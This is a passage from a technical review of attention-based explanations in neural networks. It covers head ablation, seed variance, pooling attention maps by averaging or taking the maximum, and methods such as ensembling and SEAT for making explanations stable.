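Researchers still regularly use attention patterns to study a transformer's general behavior, such as whether one head usually links verbs to their objects. They can check a general claim like this on thousands of new sentences, and a few unusual attention maps do not refute it. A claim that the model gave a particular answer because of one word concerns a single prediction instead. Jain and Wiegreffe, who by 2023 doubted the value of attention patterns for explaining single predictions, list studies that use these patterns to investigate grammar, copying and factual recall in transformers.

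*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how research on attention heads moved from looking at attention patterns to testing them. Early studies of BERT found heads that linked "baked" to "cake", or "her" to "lawyer". Such patterns suggest what a head does, but they don't show that the model needs that head. To test that, researchers disable the head and measure how performance changes. They can set the head's output to zero or replace it with the head's average output over many texts, which is less likely to put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

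Testing each head separately in the LLaMA model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer takes 1,600 evaluations, and the results can still be hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng report that many heads have specialised functions, yet researchers can remove most of them without a catastrophic loss of performance. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, as with the two compliments in the film review.

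Disabling a head also tests the whole head, including its value vectors, not just its attention map. The bracket model with uniform attention could depend completely on its head even though the map is uninformative. To test whether a head's attention pattern matters, a researcher has to change the attention weights while keeping the value vectors fixed, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as the head's proposed function predicts.

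## Whether pooling attention across models gives a safer explanation

Another training run may produce a different heatmap for the same input, as the bracket experiments and Wiegreffe and Pinter's seed test showed. One proposed safeguard is to train several models, give them all the same input, and combine their attention weights token by token.

### Average and maximum

Let aₘₜ be the weight that model m gives to token t, and let M be the number of models. The two simplest ways to combine the weights are

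average: āₜ = (a₁ₜ + a₂ₜ + … + a_Mₜ) / M

maximum: âₜ = max(a₁ₜ, a₂ₜ, …, a_Mₜ)

In the table, three sound models (A, B and C) read a text of four tokens. A faulty model, D, then joins them.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
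| Average of A, B and C | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Maximum of A, B and C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Model D (faulty) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Average of all four | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Maximum of all four | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 2.35 |

Averaging the weights of the three sound models ranks token 1 first, as two of the models do, and the averaged weights still sum to 1. Taking the maximum weight for each token ranks tokens 1 and 2 equally. The maximum suits anyone who, like Jain and Wallace, wants a map to highlight every plausible explanation, but its weights no longer sum to 1.

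Adding model D makes the maximum rank token 4 first, although only one model attends to it. The average still ranks token 1 first, but token 4 moves ahead of token 2. These two tokens each rank first in one model, but token 4 has the higher average because D concentrates its attention more than B does.

Adding more sound models reduces a faulty model's effect on the average weight but not on the maximum. If 19 sound models give token 4 a weight of 0.10 and one faulty model gives it 0.85, the average is 0.14 and the maximum is 0.85. If one training run in twenty is faulty, a pool of 20 models has a 64% chance of containing at least one faulty model, so a larger pool makes the maximum more likely to reflect a fault.

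The average also hides disagreement between models. Models A and B alone average to (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10), but so would two models that each had exactly those weights. Showing the range of weights for each token next to the average would distinguish these cases.

### How much attention varies between seeds

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, measured how much attention varies between models that could be pooled. (This is Rishabh Jain, not the Sarthak Jain of *Attention is not Explanation*.) They trained convolutional and LSTM classifiers like Jain and Wallace's with ten random seeds each and compared which words received the most attention. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words differed from seed to seed. In one example, two models classified a text correctly with high confidence while attending to completely different words.

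For comparison, two random selections of a fifth of the words, the share used in the plots, would differ in about 80% of their words. Models trained with different seeds therefore agree more than they would by chance, but one model's heatmap still doesn't reliably show what another's will look like. The disagreement was especially large on the diabetes notes, where Wiegreffe and Pinter had also found it.

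Gradients and LIME varied with the seed much as attention did, so switching from attention to another attribution method doesn't remove the variation. Part of it presumably comes from real differences between the models.

Madhyastha and Jain averaged the network's learned parameters over the steps of training, rather than pooling attention maps, and started each new pass through the data from that average. This reduced the variation in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average, and in one comparison it reduced the divergence between attention distributions by about 60%. Accuracy mostly did not drop, although the convolutional model lost 1.5 points on the diabetes notes. This method produces a single model with a single attention map, so it takes less compute to run than a pool of models.

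### A test with known important items

Researchers need to know which parts of the input matter to test whether pooled maps are better, and not just more stable. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) built nine synthetic tasks where these parts are known in *Is Attention Interpretation?*. In each task, a model classifies sets of 250 items. Depending on the task, an item is a list of four numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, an image of a handwritten digit, or the protein measurements of one cell from a breast tumour.

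Three rules determine whether a set is positive. The simplest requires at least one important item. The AND rule requires two different important types, such as a 3 and a 9 in the digit task, and the XOR rule requires exactly one of the two types. The training labels apply to whole sets and don't mark which items are important. The models encode each item separately before attention averages the encodings, so each weight belongs to one item, unlike in an LSTM.

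For each task, Haab and colleagues chose the five model configurations (settings such as layer sizes and learning rate) with the highest validation accuracy and trained each with 100 seeds. They scored a model's attention by how well it separated important items from unimportant ones in positive sets. The score is roughly the probability that a random important item receives more attention than a random unimportant one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They counted an explanation as bad if it scored 0.65 or less.

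They then averaged the attention of 20 models, either from one configuration or from several.

| Data and rule | Average score | Correlation between accuracy and score | Bad: 1 model | Bad: 20 models, one configuration | Bad: 20 models, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, at least one | 0.75 | 0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian, AND | 0.59 | 0.50 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
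| Gaussian, XOR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, at least one | 0.80 | −0.03 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, AND | 0.69 | −0.01 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits, XOR | 0.84 | 0.12 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, at least one | 0.76 | 0 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, AND | 0.75 | 0.07 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, XOR | 0.77 | 0.04 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Most single models had reasonable attention maps, except on Gaussian AND, but accuracy was a poor guide to which models did. In two of the tasks every model was perfectly accurate, so accuracy couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones (the table gives the correlation between accuracy and explanation quality as 0). On the digit and cell tasks, the correlation never exceeded 0.12.

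Keeping only the most accurate models doesn't solve the problem either. Among the most accurate tenth of the models in one configuration for digits XOR, the best and worst scores were 0.83 apart. The maximum score is 1, so the worst of these models scored 0.17 or less, which means it usually gave unimportant items more attention than important ones.

Pooling 20 models of one configuration reduced the share of bad explanations on eight of the nine tasks, and to zero on six. Pooling models of different configurations reduced it to zero on seven. Pooling within one configuration left the share at 5.3% on the simplest Gaussian task. That figure is an average over the five configurations, and Haab and colleagues report that pooling failed badly for some of them but worked for others. Someone who trains many copies of a single architecture could therefore still get bad explanations, even with more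 seeds.

The zeros are less certain than they look. Haab and colleagues formed 30 pools for each configuration, probably from the 100 models they had already trained, in which case the pools shared many members. The tasks are also much simpler than language, where a word's importance often depends on its neighbours.

They suspect that averaging still failed in some cases because the models agreed too little, and they suggest trying majority voting in future. If every model in the first example votes for the token it attends to most, token 1 gets two votes and tokens 2 and 4 get one each. Voting would stop a model from gaining influence by concentrating its attention. But it needs most of the models to be right, and on Gaussian AND more than two thirds of single models had bad explanations.

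### Indirect evidence on the maximum

There appears to be no published test of the maximum across separately trained models. Two studies compare it with the average in other settings.

In *Predicting enzymatic function of protein sequences with attention*, Buton, Coste and Le Cunff (2023) pooled attention within a single transformer. Their model reads a protein as a sequence of amino acids and predicts which reaction the protein speeds up. They tried 13 ways of reducing the attention weights from every layer and head to one number per amino acid, and compared the results with a database of known catalytic sites, the amino acids directly involved in the reaction. The 992 proteins in the database average 439 amino acids each, of which about five are catalytic.

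| Method | Agreement with known sites (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Averaging twice | 98.0 |
| LIME | 93.5 |
| Attention in the last layer | 87.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.4 |
| Taking the maximum twice | 66.3 |
| Random scores | 42.5 |

Taking the maximum twice means taking it once over the heads and once over the attention that an amino acid receives from all the others. The other variants that used the attention an amino acid receives all scored above 90, including those that combined one maximum with one average. Taking one maximum therefore did little harm, while taking two in a row did a lot. Taking the maximum over the heads of each transformer and then over several transformers would also mean taking two in a row.

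The comparison measures agreement with known biology more than faithfulness to the model, because the model may not have used the known catalytic sites. In the worst case, the averaged map ranked a protein's only catalytic site 887th out of 907 amino acids. But the map's top ten included two places where the protein binds other molecules, and the model may well have used these to recognise the protein.

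Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, pooled the scores of twelve attribution methods applied to one image classifier. The methods produce scores on different scales, so they tried three ways of rescaling the scores before pooling them. (Attention weights from different models already share a scale because each set sums to 1.) Under two of the rescalings, taking the maximum score and taking the average did equally well on a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first. But the top-scoring pixel lay on the object in 79% of images with the average and 66 to 67% with the maximum. Under the third rescaling, the maximum did better on this second measure, with 75% against 70%.

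Neither study shows how the maximum would behave across models trained with different seeds. A single faulty model can raise the maximum, which is a stronger reason for caution than either study's result.

### Why averaging reduces error, and when it fails

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* gives the usual mathematical argument for averaging. As *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) puts it, an average can never be worse than the average of its members. To see why, suppose that a single correct explanation a* exists, and measure error by the sum of squared differences from it. Then

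average error of the models = error of the pooled map + disagreement among the models

where disagreement is the models' average squared distance from the pooled map. Disagreement can't be negative, so the pooled map's error can't exceed the models' average error.

If tokens 1 and 2 matter equally and the others not at all, then a* = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Models A, B and C from the first table then have errors of 0.22, 0.22 and 0.12, which average 0.187. The pooled map's error is 0.049, and the disagreement is the 0.138 difference between that and the average.

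However, averaging doesn't guarantee an improvement on the best model. If the correct explanation is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), model A's map matches it exactly, while the pooled map has an error of 0.109. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) averages several attribution methods on the explicit assumption that all of them are equally good estimators. If a user knows that one is better, averaging it with worse ones can give a less accurate explanation than using it alone.

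Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, found such failures in practice. They used ten attribution methods to find the 20 most important patches of an image, covered those patches, and measured how well the classifier performed. If an explanation is good, the classifier should perform badly once those patches are covered. The table gives their results for one network on ImageNet photographs and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. The Borda count, a voting method, gives each patch points for its place in each explanation's ranking and adds up the points.

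| Explanation | ImageNet (lower is better) | DermaMNIST (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count of all ten | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count of selected methods | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Averaging all ten did worse than the best method on both datasets. Xu and colleagues explain this with a noise model in which a ranking becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from the correct one. A voting method that relies on this model can fail if some explanations are wrong in another way, such as by sharing a bias. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled only the top-ranked explanations, choosing a group whose distances from the pooled ranking fitted the expected pattern.

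The selected groups beat the best single method on this test. On ImageNet, however, the best single method did better on a related measure based on changes in the predicted label, scoring 0.34 against 0.37 or more for the selected groups (lower is better). Some of the groups' gain may come simply from leaving out weak methods.

Their noise model matters more here than their assumption that the explanations are independent. When they trained models on separate parts of the data to make the explanations more independent, the pooled results hardly changed. This suggests that pooling attention across twenty models trained on the same data can still be worthwhile, but that if the models share a bias, the pooled attention map will be stable and wrong.

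### A pooled map may describe no single model

The main objection to pooling is that the maps may not estimate the same thing. The error formula assumes one correct explanation for all the models. That assumption makes sense if the question is which parts of the data matter, as in Haab and colleagues' tasks. Xu and colleagues call finding those parts data discovery, and distinguish it from explaining a model.

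If the question is which tokens each model used, each model has its own correct explanation. Suppose that models A, B and C depend on the tokens in proportion to their attention. Their maps then have no error, and replacing each map with the average introduces an average error of 0.138, the same disagreement that counted as the improvement before. A doctor using model B would see token 1 ranked highest, although model B relied mostly on token 2.

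Haab and colleagues' results don't rule out that some of their gains came about this way. In the simplest tasks, about 125 of the 250 items in a positive set are important, and any one of them is enough to determine the label. Suppose a model attends strongly to only ten of these and gives every other item the same small weight. Its attention score is 0.54, which counts as bad, even though the map may correctly show what the model used. If 20 such models each choose ten important items at random, their average highlights about 81% of the important items and scores 0.91. Pooling then describes the data far better, but it hasn't corrected any mistake about a model.

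Some of the bad models do seem to have been worse than this. Haab and colleagues describe them as having nearly uniform attention except on a small minority of items, which weren't always important. But even a uniform map can accurately record how a model weighted its inputs, as it did for the bracket model with uniform attention.

The objection matters a great deal to a hospital that wants to know why its own model flagged a patient, but less to a biologist looking for cells associated with a dangerous tumour, who can check the highlighted cells in the laboratory.

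### When the ensemble makes the prediction

A hospital could avoid the objection by using all the models together, so that the pooled map is about a predictor it actually uses. Many systems already average the outputs of several models, because such an ensemble is often more accurate than one model.

This reply works exactly for gradients, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Averaging the models' gradient maps therefore gives the ensemble's gradient map. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested how stable such explanations are. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 small neural networks that differed only in their random seed, grouped them into separate ensembles of up to 20, and explained the ensembles' predictions.

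Ley and colleagues counted two explanations as matching if they had the same five most important features with the same signs. On a dataset about borrowers who fail to repay, the median chance of a match rose from 50% for single models to 95% for large ensembles. On home-equity loans, it rose from about 0% to 40% with 12 models per ensemble. They reached a similar level with only two trained models per ensemble by adding slightly altered copies of the models and other models that lay between them.

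Averaging scores across independent models necessarily makes them more stable. If a feature's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.30, the average over 20 independent models varies with a standard deviation of 0.07. The explanations of large ensembles therefore converge whether or not the explanation method is faithful. Beyond this stability, an ensemble ensures that the prediction and the explanation come from the same group of models.

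For attention, the reply is incomplete, because the average of the weights doesn't show what each token contributes to the ensemble's output. If the ensemble averages output scores, token t contributes

(1/M) Σₘ aₘₜuₘₜ

where uₘₜ is model m's token score, as in the earlier sections. This is the average of the products, not the product of the averages. In the following example, two models read two tokens, and both have an output score of 1.

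| | Token 1: weight | Token 1: score | Token 1: contribution | Token 2: weight | Token 2: score | Token 2: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Second model | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | | 0.3 | 0.3 | | 0.7 |

The pooled attention map gives 70% of the weight to token 1, but 70% of the ensemble's output comes from token 2. Both models give token 1 the most weight, so their agreement doesn't prevent this mismatch. Averaging each token's contributions instead of its weights would fix this example, although it wouldn't show what an encoder had copied from one token to another. Taking the maximum weight across models is worse than averaging, since the ensemble doesn't use only the largest weights.

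In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained the ten members of an ensemble to have similar explanations. They added a second network that predicts which member an explanation came from, and trained the members to increase its errors. The explanations were SHAP values rather than attention weights. The ensemble averages its members' predictions.

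Explanations became more consistent between training runs on all six medical and biological tasks, with increases of 13 to 315%, but some models became less accurate. On diabetes classification, consistency rose from 0.59 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect), but accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, while an ordinary ensemble kept it at 83%. Eleven points is a large loss for a medical classifier, although Watson and colleagues consider the losses in accuracy slight and worth accepting. On classifying organisms into kingdoms by their genes, accuracy rose from 85% to 89%, but an ordinary ensemble reached 90%.

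They also point out that the ensemble members could make the second network's task impossible by giving every feature the same importance. To do this, the members would have to predict the same class for every input, so the ensemble would be useless even though its explanations were perfectly consistent. They found that the SHAP values were about as faithful to the new ensembles as to ordinary models, so the gains in consistency probably don't come from less faithful explanations.

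### Training one model for stable attention

Pooling 20 models means training and running 20 models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, instead train one set of attention weights to be stable. SEAT (Stable and Explainable Attention) starts from a trained model with attention a and looks for new attention ã that meets three conditions for every input:

D(ŷ(ã), ŷ(a)) ≤ γ (the prediction stays close to the original)

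Vₖ(ã, a) ≥ β (the k most attended tokens largely stay the same)

D′(ŷ(ã), ŷ(ã + δ)) ≤ α for every change δ of size at most R (small changes to the attention hardly affect the prediction)

D and D′ measure the difference between two predictions, and Vₖ is the share of the top k tokens that the two attention maps have in common. Training searches for the most damaging change δ, then adjusts the attention to reduce that damage while keeping the predictions and top tokens close to the originals.

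Hu and colleagues tested SEAT on recurrent networks and BERT. In the recurrent networks, SEAT's attention varied less between random seeds than ordinary attention did on three sentiment and hate-speech datasets. They also replaced one word of each text with its closest synonym. In BERT on SST, SEAT reduced the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention maps before and after the replacement from 0.315 to almost zero, while F1 fell only from 0.912 to 0.907. A map that always highlighted the same positions would also have a divergence of zero, so this result alone doesn't show that SEAT's maps are informative.

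The removal tests are better evidence. On all four datasets and with all three architectures, the words SEAT ranked highest did better than those ranked highest by ordinary attention, both when the model received only those words and when they were removed from its input. This is more direct evidence of faithfulness than pooling studies have provided, because it concerns the outputs of the model being explained.

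Still, SEAT's third condition conflicts, at least for small changes in attention, with Jain and Wallace's requirement that different attention should lead to a different prediction. A model with identical hidden states at every position would meet SEAT's condition perfectly, but its attention map would be meaningless.

SEAT can also carry over a bad explanation, because its second condition requires the new map to keep most of the original's top tokens. If the original came from one of the accurate models in Haab and colleagues' experiments that attended to the wrong items, SEAT would tend to preserve those items. Pooling attention across models might reduce the weight on them, but the resulting map would no longer describe that particular model.
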